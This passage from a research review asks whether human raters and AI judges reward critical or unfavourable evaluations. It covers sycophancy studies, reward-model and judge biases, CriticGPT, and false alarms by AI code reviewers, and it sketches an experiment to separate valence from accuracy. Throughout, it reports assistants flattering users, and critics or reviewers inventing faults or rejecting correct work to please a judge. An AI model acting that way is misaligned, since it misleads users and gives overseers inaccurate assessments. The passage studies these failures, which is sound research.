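No study seems to have asked people to compare two AI-written reviews that differ only in their verdict and say which is better or which reviewer seems more intelligent. Such a study could exist in education or marketing research, described in different terms. *The Future of Feedback* (2026) proposes using AI to vary the tone and other features of feedback to see how they affect learners' trust and acceptance, which suggests the question is still open.

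In a partly similar experiment, reported in *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025), people received critical feedback on their writing, in some cases with a positive summary written by AI. Those who got the summary felt more competent to revise, but this measure doesn't show how competent they thought the reviewer was.

In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), participants rated an AI manager that had either selected them as the best player or rejected them. They rated it as less competent, fair and trustworthy when it rejected them than when it selected them. Rejected participants judged the manager somewhat less harshly if the researchers had described it as highly competent, but the description explained only about 1–2% of the variation in their ratings. These results are the opposite of what Amabile found,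 but the participants were being evaluated themselves, and losing a contest is quite different from reading a reasoned critique.

### Which features raters prefer

Researchers have mostly studied raters' preference for agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, published in 2023, Sharma, Tong and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, the early Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or less assertive. The researchers then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices:

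P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is 1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither does, and α is the weight raters give the feature. The function σ turns the sum into a probability, as the Bradley–Terry formula does with a difference in rewards, so each α works like the reward for one feature.

The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not been fitted to, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also preferred truthful responses.

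No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. The worked example of how training amplifies a preference assumed that onlookers choose unfounded criticism 55% of the time. That is 5 points above an even split, which would be one of the stronger influences on raters compared with the features in these data. The comparison is loose, because most conversations with an AI model don't involve reviewing anything, so a feature that matters a lot in reviews could have little effect across the whole dataset.

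Bhattacharjee and colleagues later re-examined HH-RLHF and two other datasets, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average, and ties were common. The largest preferences for validation often occurred when agreement was appropriate. So even for sycophancy, the best-studied bias, preference data are less one-sided than is usually described.

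### Confident wording and unfavourable verdicts

Readers can easily mistake confidence for severity. "The section on cost omits the extra drivers" and "The section on cost may perhaps leave something out" are both critical, but only the first is confident. A reviewer can also be just as confident when praising.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, also from 2023, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo used hidden instructions to vary how confident several language models sounded. Some instructions asked for an assertive response, as if the model were very knowledgeable, and others for a cautious one, as if it didn't know the topic. Another pair asked for complex or simple language. Crowdworkers annotated 1,500 outputs as onlookers. One group rated overall quality, another marked errors and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The researchers also checked 300 outputs for each type of error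 themselves.

The crowdworkers undercounted factual errors, especially in assertive outputs. They also reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, though the researchers found fewer, probably because cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, which might mean that raters reward confidence or that good answers tend to sound confident.

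The researchers suspected that a text seems truer when its author sounds intelligent. Crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors didn't vary significantly with the complexity of the outputs, even though the researchers found fewer errors in the complex ones. This is slight evidence against the idea that seeming intelligent improves a rating, although nobody asked the crowdworkers how intelligent the author seemed.

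The experiment didn't test whether raters respond differently to praise and criticism. The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, which rarely involve criticizing anyone's work. Hosking and colleagues also used a program that detects positive and negative sentiment as a rough measure of assertiveness, so the confident outputs may have been more positive too. Their results suggest that raters would be less likely to catch an invented fault if it were stated confidently, but the same is true of undeserved praise. Raters' trust in confidence would favour criticism only if critical reviews were usually more confident than positive ones.

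As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an output that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly scored it lower than the relevant output more than 97% of the time. But they also rated it as less factual, although its factual accuracy didn't depend on the prompt. The researchers suspect that a first impression of quality influenced the more specific judgements. If so, asking raters to score accuracy separately might not remove the credit that a critical review gets for sounding clever.

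### When users say what they think of the text

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether feedback from AI assistants depends on what the user says about a text. They asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. Then they asked again after adding a sentence such as "I wrote the poem" or "I really dislike the poem". The assistants were more positive about texts the user said they liked or had written, and more negative about texts the user said they disliked.

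Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeated the test with GPT-5.4-mini, both without special instructions and with instructions to judge claims on their merits. GPT-4o compared each piece of feedback with the feedback GPT-5.4-mini gave without the added sentence. The table shows how often the feedback was more positive with the added sentence, excluding ties, so 50% would mean no overall shift.

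| What the user said about the text | Ordinary model | Model told to be objective |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" it | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" it | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" it | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" it | 2.2% | 7.1% |

For the ordinary model, the third row is only slightly below 50%. It should be well below if raters had taught the model to be harsher about other people's work. But this test is weak because the model may already have been harsh when the user said nothing about who wrote the text. It also doesn't show whether any of the criticism was false.

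The last row shows that manufactured criticism could also come from agreeing with the user. When the user disliked a text, the ordinary model's feedback on the same text became more negative in nearly 98% of the comparisons that weren't ties. This could happen even if no rater had ever been impressed by a critic, so a developer who finds that a model criticizes too much should check whether users have hinted that they want criticism.

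Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2's feedback became more sycophantic during reinforcement learning. The model was already somewhat sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training probably contributed too.

### Chatbots that disapprove or disagree

The best evidence on how people judge an AI that responds to them unfavourably comes from discussions of their conduct and opinions. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom users of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of that person's behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to approve or disapprove.

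Participants rated the quality of the response, how likely they were to use the same source again, and two kinds of trust. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), "performance trust" combines ratings of how dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous the model seemed. It is the closest of these measures to perceived competence. "Moral trust" covers qualities such as truthfulness and integrity. The table shows the estimated advantage of the approving responses in points. Quality and future use were rated from 1 to 7, and trust from 0 to 7.

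| Experiment | Quality | Performance trust | Moral trust | Future use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like style (804 people) | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, human or AI source (801 people) | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat (800 people) | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

Participants thought the disapproving responses came from a less capable source, even though in the first two experiments most forum users would have agreed with the disapproval. The figures for performance trust would have been negative if participants had seen disapproval as a sign of competence.

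In the live chats, the researchers instructed the disapproving model to treat participants' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever they had done. The criticism was therefore manufactured, though it concerned behaviour rather than work. The other model approved just as unconditionally, and participants preferred it and thought it was more capable.

The experiments can't show whether approval raised the ratings or disapproval lowered them, because they had no neutral condition. The researchers left it out because participants often took neutral responses as implicit approval. Telling someone that they treated their sister badly is also much more personal than telling them that their essay overlooks some bus drivers. In the imagined disputes, the disapproving replies also made different arguments from the approving ones, because the researchers had GPT-4o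 rewrite its approving replies to follow the reasoning of forum users.

The first experiment provides some evidence on the compensation effect. If this effect applied to chatbots, the machine-like replies should have seemed more capable than the warm ones, but Cheng and colleagues found no significant effect of style on performance trust. This isn't a strong test, because a machine-like reply may not seem cold in the way an irritable person does.

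In the second experiment, participants read replies supposedly from either a person or an AI. They rated the supposed human higher for quality (by 0.64 points) and performance trust (by 0.56), although the text was the same. The overall advantage of approval remained when the researchers accounted for the supposed source.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a preprint by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, covers political disagreement. Across three experiments with 3,285 participants, people preferred chatbots that validated their views to chatbots that challenged them, and saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. The topics included gun control and abortion, and the third experiment separated validation from the presentation of facts (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than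 average"*). Validation was the main reason people enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots, while one-sided facts were the main reason their views became more extreme.

A biased chatbot can still seem intelligent, so this result doesn't directly contradict Amabile's. It resembles Kim and Goodman's finding that people thought less of product reviewers whose verdicts they didn't expect. Someone with firm views on gun control presumably expects a fair adviser to agree with them.

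Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was the ordinary model with no special instructions, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and one put accuracy before agreement. Including the ordinary model helps to distinguish raters rewarding flattery from raters penalising candour. On a five-point scale, participants gave the accuracy-focused version 3.73 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.26 and 4.41 for the ordinary model. They also found the accuracy-focused version less respectful, although it had been told to be respectful.

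Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the ordinary model. But the ordinary model was already fairly sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views in 71.7% of cases on one benchmark, so more flattery may have had little further effect. The researchers also didn't vary tone and agreement separately, so participants may have objected more to how the accuracy-focused version expressed disagreement than to the disagreement itself.

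People may take criticism seriously even from a chatbot they don't like. Participants became less confident in their opinion after 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-focused version, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary model. The overall difference between the four versions wasn't quite statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. If the difference is real, a chatbot can influence people who don't like it, and preference data would record only their dislike.

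In Naveed and Fain's second study, which was more like reviewing an essay, 198 people drafted two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions of the assistant. Those with the accuracy-focused version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the ordinary model, but the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly. The paper reports ratings of the assistant only for the policy discussions, so it is unclear whether people thought a more critical editor was more competent.

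### How little is known about onlookers

All these experiments on disagreement tested people who received the replies or imagined receiving them. Those who imagined it favoured the approving replies at least as much as people who discussed their own conflicts did. Developers collecting preference data can tell raters to judge an answer as if they had asked for it themselves. This could make onlookers judge more like recipients, which would weaken any advantage that criticism has with onlookers.

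The closest test with real onlookers is another experiment by Sharma and colleagues. They collected 266 common misconceptions and, for each, produced two responses to a user who believed it. One response agreed convincingly, and the other corrected the user and explained why. Five crowdworkers, who hadn't expressed the misconception and had no internet access, then chose the response they preferred from each pair. They usually chose the correction, but did so less often when the misconception was harder to recognize as false.

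These raters evidently didn't much mind seeing someone else contradicted. But the corrections were also true, so we can't tell from their choices whether they admired contradiction itself. If disagreement made a response look clever, corrections should have kept an advantage even when raters couldn't tell which response was right. Their advantage shrank on the harder misconceptions, which hints that disagreement alone didn't impress raters. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the corrections, because the researchers had picked each agreeing response as the best of 4,096 attempts according to a reward model.

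The reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on human choices, scored a response that agreed with a misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time. This fits the idea that readers give criticism more credit when they can see the reasoning behind it, although the explanation also made the correction more informative.

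The measurements for recipients can replace one of the invented numbers in the earlier example, the 35% rate at which recipients choose the critical version. In the live chats, the 0.46-point gap in quality ratings was about a third of a standard deviation, judging by its confidence interval. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a random participant's rating of the disapproving model would exceed another's rating of the approving model about 41% of the time. NeurIPS authors judging reviews of their own papers preferred the unfavourable review only 18% of the time.

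Suppose, as before, that onlookers choose the critical version 55% of the time. If recipients choose it 41% of the time, onlookers would have to supply more than 64% of the labels for a majority of the pooled labels to favour the critical version. If recipients choose it 18% of the time, onlookers would have to supply more than 86%. The 55% figure is still hypothetical, and if onlookers choose the critical version half the time or less, no mixture of the two groups would produce a majority for it.

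## Studies of language models as judges of criticism

Model judges might have learned to perceive critics as intelligent from text in which people call critics incisive and enthusiasts gushing. Training on human ratings could have led to the same perception or the opposite one, since people mostly preferred chatbots that approved of them.

Developers also train models to be polite. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that the amount of praise models gave varied far less than the amount users deserved. Such a model might give severe reviews low scores because they differ from what it would write. Models' lack of social status might affect whether they criticize, but probably not how they rate critics, because Amabile's readers also had no status at stake when they rated reviewers they would never meet.

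Studies of model judges can measure three easily confused things: the score a judge gives a gloomy explanation, such as one of how bus fares work, the score it gives a critical review of an essay, and its estimate of the reviewer's intelligence. Developers would use the score for the review to train a model that gives feedback, and Amabile measured the estimate of intelligence. Nearly all the controlled experiments have measured the score for writing like the gloomy explanation.

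### Answers in a negative tone

In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), Ye, Wang and colleagues tested six judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 500 mathematics and science questions, each with a better and a worse answer. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote one of the two answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful while keeping its content, and the judges compared the pair again. The table shows how often the verdict stayed the same, averaged over the six judges. When neither answer was rewritten, the verdict stayed the same at least 97% of the time.

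| Added tone | Better answer rewritten | Worse answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 72% | 92% |
| Sad | 36% | 94% |
| Angry | 36% | 95% |
| Fearful | 34% | 95% |

A negative tone usually made the better answer lose and hardly ever helped the worse answer, which is the reverse of what we'd expect if the judges took negativity as a sign of ability. However, the judges may have been reacting to a tone that was out of place, since an angry explanation of a dot product is strange, and even a cheerful tone made the better answer lose more than a quarter of its verdicts. These six models are also long out of date, although *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) still uses the same data and metrics to test newer kinds of judge.

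The more important limitation is that these answers contain no criticism. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025) uses a similar prompt, which tells a model to make a phrase sound "less appealing or unfavorable without altering its meaning". Applying that prompt to book reviews instead of facts would produce text much closer to Amabile's edited reviews.

Later experiments found smaller effects of tone. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, tested 18 judges, seven of them reward models. They started with pairs of responses that people had compared. A language model added a feature, such as extra length, to the worse response and removed it from the better one. A stronger model then discarded any pair in which these edits had changed which response was better. The table shows the percentage of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong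 after the edits.

| Feature added to the worse response | Most robust judge | Median judge | Least robust judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11% | 31% | 74% |
| Assertiveness | 6% | 21% | 68% |
| Agreement with the user | 8% | 19% | 50% |
| Concrete detail | 1% | 17% | 75% |
| Emotional tone | 3% | 11% | 51% |

For the reward models, the figure for emotional tone was between 5% and 15%. Some of this is probably ordinary inconsistency, since across all the biases tested, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts went from right to wrong and 291 went from wrong to right. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the worse answer sounds delighted and the better one begins with "Regrettably", so a judge that changed its verdict would be favouring the more cheerful answer.

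*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a general "negativity bias" in seven judges, but its negative cues are mostly unflattering information about an answer, such as a label attributing it to GPT-2. The paper gives separate figures for tone in one small judge, Llama-3.1-8B. Negative sentiment lowered that judge's scores by only 0.07 points on a 1-to-10 scale, compared with 0.60 for the negative version of the paper's length test.

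Reward models sometimes give higher scores to negative words, depending on the prompt. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examines how reward models score individual tokens, which are words or parts of words. Positive words scored higher when the prompt was about the best thing ever, and negative words when it was about the worst. This is sensible for those prompts, but a reward model might also give higher scores to negative words whenever a user asks what is wrong with an essay, even if nothing is.

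### Ratings of critiques and peer reviews

Some researchers build a preference for criticism into the judge's instructions. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks judges whether feedback "successfully addresses the story's biggest issue". *Graph-Guided Passage Retrieval for Author-Centric Structured Feedback* (2025) defines a helpful review as one that identifies important issues and explains them clearly. These criteria are reasonable for work that has problems, but a judge following them would have no way to reward a reviewer who correctly found nothing to fix. A model trained on such scores could learn to invent faults even if no judge associated criticism with intelligence.

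In *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate 3,563 peer reviews of machine learning papers. They gave the model the text of each review, the conference and the reviewer's rating of the paper, but not the paper itself. The model scored each review on nine features, such as whether the reviewer cited specific evidence, and gave it an overall reasoning score from 1 to 5.

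Chen and colleagues checked whether the judge's scores for 1,155 of the reviews depended on how prominently the conference had featured the paper. These reviews were written by people, about papers accepted at three conferences in 2025. Reviews of papers chosen for talks were presumably more favourable than reviews of papers chosen for posters, so if the judge had rewarded harshness, the poster reviews should have scored higher. But within each conference, the average scores differed by at most 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. People who rated NeurIPS reviews of other researchers' papers showed a similarly flat pattern. However, all the papers had been accepted, so probably few of the reviews were very hostile.

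Length had a clearer effect, as it did when people rated padded reviews at NeurIPS. Chen and colleagues also included 101 reviews from an AI reviewing system. These scored 0.65 points higher on average than the human reviews, but the gap fell to 0.17 after controlling for length and conference. *MM-CRITIC* (2025) likewise suggests that GPT-4.1 gives higher scores to longer and more elaborate critiques.

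Detail is harder to control for. According to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), most language models use a wider vocabulary when they describe a paper's weaknesses than when they describe its strengths. "The cost section counts the lost fares but not the extra drivers" is more specific than "the cost section is thorough", and a judge that prefers it may be rewarding only its specificity. Matching the reviews' length wouldn't remove this difference. The favourable review has to be equally specific, for example by naming the footnote that accounts for the drivers. It also has to be equally confident, because assertiveness changed verdicts about twice as often as emotional tone did for the median judge tested by Zhou and colleagues.

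In a small experiment, Chen and colleagues compared reviews matched for length and detail. For each of 35 papers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified one serious concern and wrote two reviews of about 250 words each, one focused on that concern and the other making only minor requests. The review with the serious concern scored higher in 33 of the 35 pairs, and the average difference in score was about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the differences.

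Both reviews were critical, so the experiment measured a preference for important criticism over trivial criticism. A developer would normally want that preference, but the judge couldn't check the paper, and nobody else had verified that the serious concerns were real. A convincing made-up concern would presumably have scored just as well. This judge would reward a reviewer of a good essay more for inventing one major flaw than for correctly pointing out a few comma errors.

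As with human raters, asking for a separate accuracy score may not help, because the nine features that Chen and colleagues measured mostly rose and fell together, with a single factor explaining 65% of their variation. Results for one judge also may not apply to a later model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet put reviews in the same category 84% of the time when it rated them twice, but it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 33% of the time.

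In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a model judge scored teaching assistants' feedback lower than human raters did, and AI feedback higher. If the harsher reviews in a dataset come mostly from people and the kinder ones from models, a judge's preference for AI writing would look like a preference for kindness.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers gave lower scores to human-written papers whose abstracts contained more negative keywords. These keywords often appeared because the papers were about biases, risks or limitations. For papers written by a language model, scores rose with the number of negative keywords. The study attributes the difference to the positive way the AI-written papers discussed these subjects. But these are only correlations, and the papers on negative topics may also have differed in quality.

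### How intelligent the critic seems

No study seems to have asked a language model to compare the intelligence of a harsh reviewer with that of a kind but equally good one. The closest work is on the impressions that models form of people who write to them. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) examines these impressions in terms of warmth and competence. For one small Llama model, words such as "hi" and "help" were typical of prompts that gave an impression of high warmth, and "tell" and "answer" were typical of those that gave an impression of low warmth. Researchers could use the same approach on book reviews to see whether reviewers who seem colder to a model also seem more competent.

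*Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026) offers a dataset on warmth and competence, but its annotators rate how competent the writer of a sentence considers the person or group being discussed, not how competent the writer seems. If a critic calls a novelist talentless, the annotation records only the low opinion of the novelist.

There is slightly more evidence on whether models find critics credible. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) tested whether people and models could identify fake product reviews. Models more often accepted a fake review as genuine when it was more positive (a correlation of −0.44 between positivity and accuracy). The paper suggests that people may distrust language that sounds promotional. If so, models lack the distrust of praise that might explain Amabile's result. However, the p-value implies a sample of only about 25 fake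 reviews, and longer fakes were also harder for the models to detect.

Xu and colleagues added notes to answers saying that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful, or that 87% had found it unhelpful. On average, the unfavourable note lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 1.56 points, and the favourable note lowered them by about 0.46 points. The judge may have given more credence to critics than to admirers. Alternatively, the presence of any such note may have lowered the score by about one point, with its content then moving the score 0.55 points up or down. Testing a neutral note would help to distinguish these explanations.

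### A test that isolates valence

None of these studies compares favourable and unfavourable reviews of equal merit. Researchers could do this with two copies of the bus essay that differ only in whether a footnote accounts for the extra drivers. They would write two reviews, one criticising the cost section for omitting the drivers and the other praising it for including them. Each review would be right about one copy and wrong about the other. The judge would choose between the two reviews for each copy, with their order varied.

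The judge can make two kinds of error:

- a is how often it chooses the critical review of the sound essay.
- b is how often it chooses the favourable review of the flawed essay.

Let v be the reward advantage that a review gets for being critical, and c the advantage it gets for being correct. In the Bradley–Terry model, the critical review leads by v + c when the flaw is real and by v − c when it isn't. The error rates therefore give

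v = ½ [ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(b / (1 − b))]

Suppose the judge prefers the critical review in 30% of cases where its complaint is invented (a), and rejects it in 10% of cases where the complaint is true (b). Then the advantage of being critical (v) is about 0.67, and the advantage of being accurate (c) is about 1.52. The judge is right 80% of the time, but it makes three times as many errors in favour of criticism as against it. Training on this judge would still discourage invented complaints, because a false complaint hurts the review more than being critical helps it. But if the judge can't tell whether the complaint is true, c is zero. If v stays the same, the critical review then wins 66% of the time, and training would encourage invented complaints. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with flaws that are hard to check, and with the essay removed.

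This design separates valence from accuracy, but not from style. If the critical review were longer, v would include any preference for length. The two reviews should match in length, detail and confidence, and researchers should use many different wordings and essays. Repeating one pair 800 times would have the same weakness as Amabile's two reviews, so about 800 different pairs would be far more informative. The reviews should be written by a model from a different family than the judge.

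A judge that can't decide may assume that student essays usually have faults, which would raise v even if the judge had no preference for critics. To prevent this, the instructions could state that half the essays contain the omission.

The judge should also explain each choice. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) scores judges by the reasons they give, because a judge can easily flag a real problem for the wrong reason. Here, a correct verdict should count as evidence that the judge checked only if the judge states in its explanation whether the footnote is there.

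To connect the result to Amabile's, researchers could ask the judge in a separate conversation to rate how intelligent each reviewer seems. They could also add a neutral review to test whether the judge rewards criticism, penalizes praise, or both. If v is positive but the judge doesn't rate the critic as more intelligent, its preference must come from something else, such as instructions to look for problems.

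People should rate the same pairs as the judge. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* distinguishes a preference model's "skew", how often it favours responses with a given feature, from its "miscalibration", how far its preferences depart from human ones. A judge that favours unfounded criticism as often as people do would have no miscalibration. Developers who checked their judge only against human ratings would therefore miss the bias, so they also need to test it on essays with known flaws.

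## What trained critics and deployed assistants do

In 2024, OpenAI used people's ratings to train a critic model, a language model that points out flaws in a piece of work. The critic invented fewer flaws than ordinary ChatGPT did. If raters admire fault-finding for its own sake, the training should have produced a model that invented more.

### OpenAI's CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the training of CriticGPT, a model that reviews computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and wrote a note on each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They then compared three critiques by models with one made up of their own notes. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings, and trained CriticGPT to score well on it.

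Contractors also scored each critique from 1 to 7 on separate questions, including whether it mentioned the inserted bug, whether it covered every severe problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes nitpicks as small, unhelpful complaints. For the overall score, contractors were instructed to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks.

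Contractors who compared critiques without knowing who had written them preferred the model's to those of human reviewers more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs. For naturally occurring bugs, according to the paper's abstract, they preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, but OpenAI gives the same figure for a comparison with ChatGPT's critiques.

This preference isn't evidence for the negative-evaluator effect, because raters could have preferred the models' critiques simply for being better. All the critiques were negative, the code did have bugs, and the models caught far more of the inserted ones than the human reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each task.

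CriticGPT produced substantially fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than ChatGPT, though both produced many more than human reviewers did. Training on raters' preferences therefore seems to have reduced manufactured criticism. But the setting made this easier, because raters had a description of the real bug and instructions to mark down nitpicks. Someone who can check a complaint has less reason to judge it by how clever it sounds.

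After training, the researchers could still make CriticGPT more or less demanding. They had it write up to 28 critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticized

With a larger bonus, critiques reported more real bugs and more invented ones. Suppose an invented complaint lowers a critique's score by 0.2. The search would choose the version without the complaint if the bonus were 0.1 per passage, and the version with it if the bonus were 0.3. The raters are the same in both cases, so the invented complaint comes entirely from the developer's decision to reward quantity.

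McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Much of the difference may come from real flaws that the first contractor missed, especially since the first group included only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. But OpenAI acknowledges that people sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing an invented problem. Contractors often didn't defer to the critic, since in the other 76% of cases they didn't accept that there was a serious problem.

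### Critics rewarded for being right

By 2025, several research groups were rewarding critics for results the groups could check instead of for raters' approval. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a critic comments on a program, another model revises it, and the revised program is run against tests. The critic is rewarded only if the revision works, so most false complaints about a broken program earn it nothing. But a critic that invents a complaint about a correct program may lose no reward, because the revision can still pass.

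*Critique-Coder* (2025) rewards correct judgements, so a critic gets no reward for calling correct work wrong. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains critics both to tell good work from bad and to give helpful feedback. *DeepCritic* (2025) has a model critique reasoning steps already known to be correct or incorrect, and revise its critique when its first verdict was wrong.

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) compares a critic rewarded for improving the work with one trained on a model judge's preferences between critiques. The preference-trained critic often wrote richer and more thorough analyses, but its suggestions tended to be vaguer and some of its criticisms were wrong. This is consistent with the judge rewarding critiques for looking clever, although it may have been rewarding detail or length.

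Rewarding correct verdicts can also make a model too critical. In *Critique to Verify* (2025), a model learning to tell right solutions from wrong ones came to call nearly all of them wrong because the training data were unbalanced. If 80% of the solutions in such data were wrong, a model that called every solution wrong would be right 80% of the time without reading any of them. Admiration for critics can't explain this behavior, since the reward came from known answers.

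### False alarms in code review

A prompt can have a similar effect without any training. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether correct and buggy solutions to programming tasks met the requirements. The models couldn't run the code. Some prompts asked only for a yes or no, some also asked for an explanation, and some asked for a fix as well. The table shows how often the models rejected correct solutions to HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems.

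| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 59% | 73% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26% | 34% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 23% | 34% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 87% | 84% |

The prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so most of the models became stricter merely because they were asked for more than a verdict. Raters' influence on training can't explain the differences between columns, because each row shows a single trained model. It could have contributed to the rejections in the first column, where even the best models rejected a quarter of the correct solutions, but ordinary mistakes could have too.

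The longer prompts seem to have worked partly as a hint that something was wrong. On a second benchmark, asking GPT-4o for an explanation and a fix cut the buggy solutions it accepted from 19 to almost none, but raised the correct solutions it rejected from 184 to 451.

Most of the invented faults were serious. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, and in 48% of them the stated reason was faulty logic, often without an example to prove it. Another 14% relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

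A newer study by Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, found far fewer false alarms. They had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches to Django, a web framework. The models could run tests and were instructed to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 2 of the 35 correct patches at every effort setting, and even at high effort it accepted 25 of the 55 wrong ones. Across all effort settings, the three models raised 27 false alarms in 315 reviews of correct patches, mostly about behaviour that the official fix shares.

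These labels are open to dispute because the researchers changed 11 of the 90 after collecting the reviews. Two of the three authors work for a company whose software uses AI reviewers in this way. Still, the reviewers' main problem was accepting bad code.

A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms when most of the work is good. Shen and colleagues counted about one in six Django patches that pass the benchmark's own tests as wrong. At that rate, about a third of the patches that Opus rejected at high effort would be correct.

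The two studies used different models, tools, prompts and code, so it is unclear which of these made false alarms rarer. Context probably matters. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that GPT-5 raised many false alarms when it saw only the changes to a program, and fewer when it could read the whole project and run it. Some criticism that looks manufactured is therefore an honest error by a reviewer who lacks context.

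OpenAI trained its own code reviewer, a successor to CriticGPT, to make fewer and more reliable comments. The aim was for each comment to satisfy

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F > 0

A comment is worth making when p, the probability that it is correct, is greater than (V + F) / (S + F), where S is the harm a correct comment prevents, V is the effort of checking it, and F is the damage from a false alarm. If V is 1 and F is 2, a warning about a bug that would do 10 units of harm is worth making at any confidence above 25%, but a warning about a slip that would do 2 units requires more than 75%. A reward based on this formula would discourage a paragraph-long comment about a comma without discouraging serious warnings.

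Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This rate doesn't measure accuracy, because people ignore some correct comments and make some changes just to satisfy a reviewer. Developers sometimes choose strictness deliberately. Trębacz and colleagues consider it acceptable for the automated graders used in training to be over-sensitive, though they warn that a model optimized to score well with such a grader could become overly cautious.

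### Reviews of research papers

AI reviewers of research papers are mostly too lenient. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), human reviewers gave submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, an average score of 4.3. GPT-5 gave 6.8, and models from the Llama and Qwen families gave 7.9. Human scores for accepted and rejected papers differed by 1.53 points, compared with 0.87 for GPT-5 and almost nothing for the Llama and Qwen models. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reports that reviews written entirely by language models gave higher scores than human reviews at every level of paper quality, and that these scores barely rose with quality.

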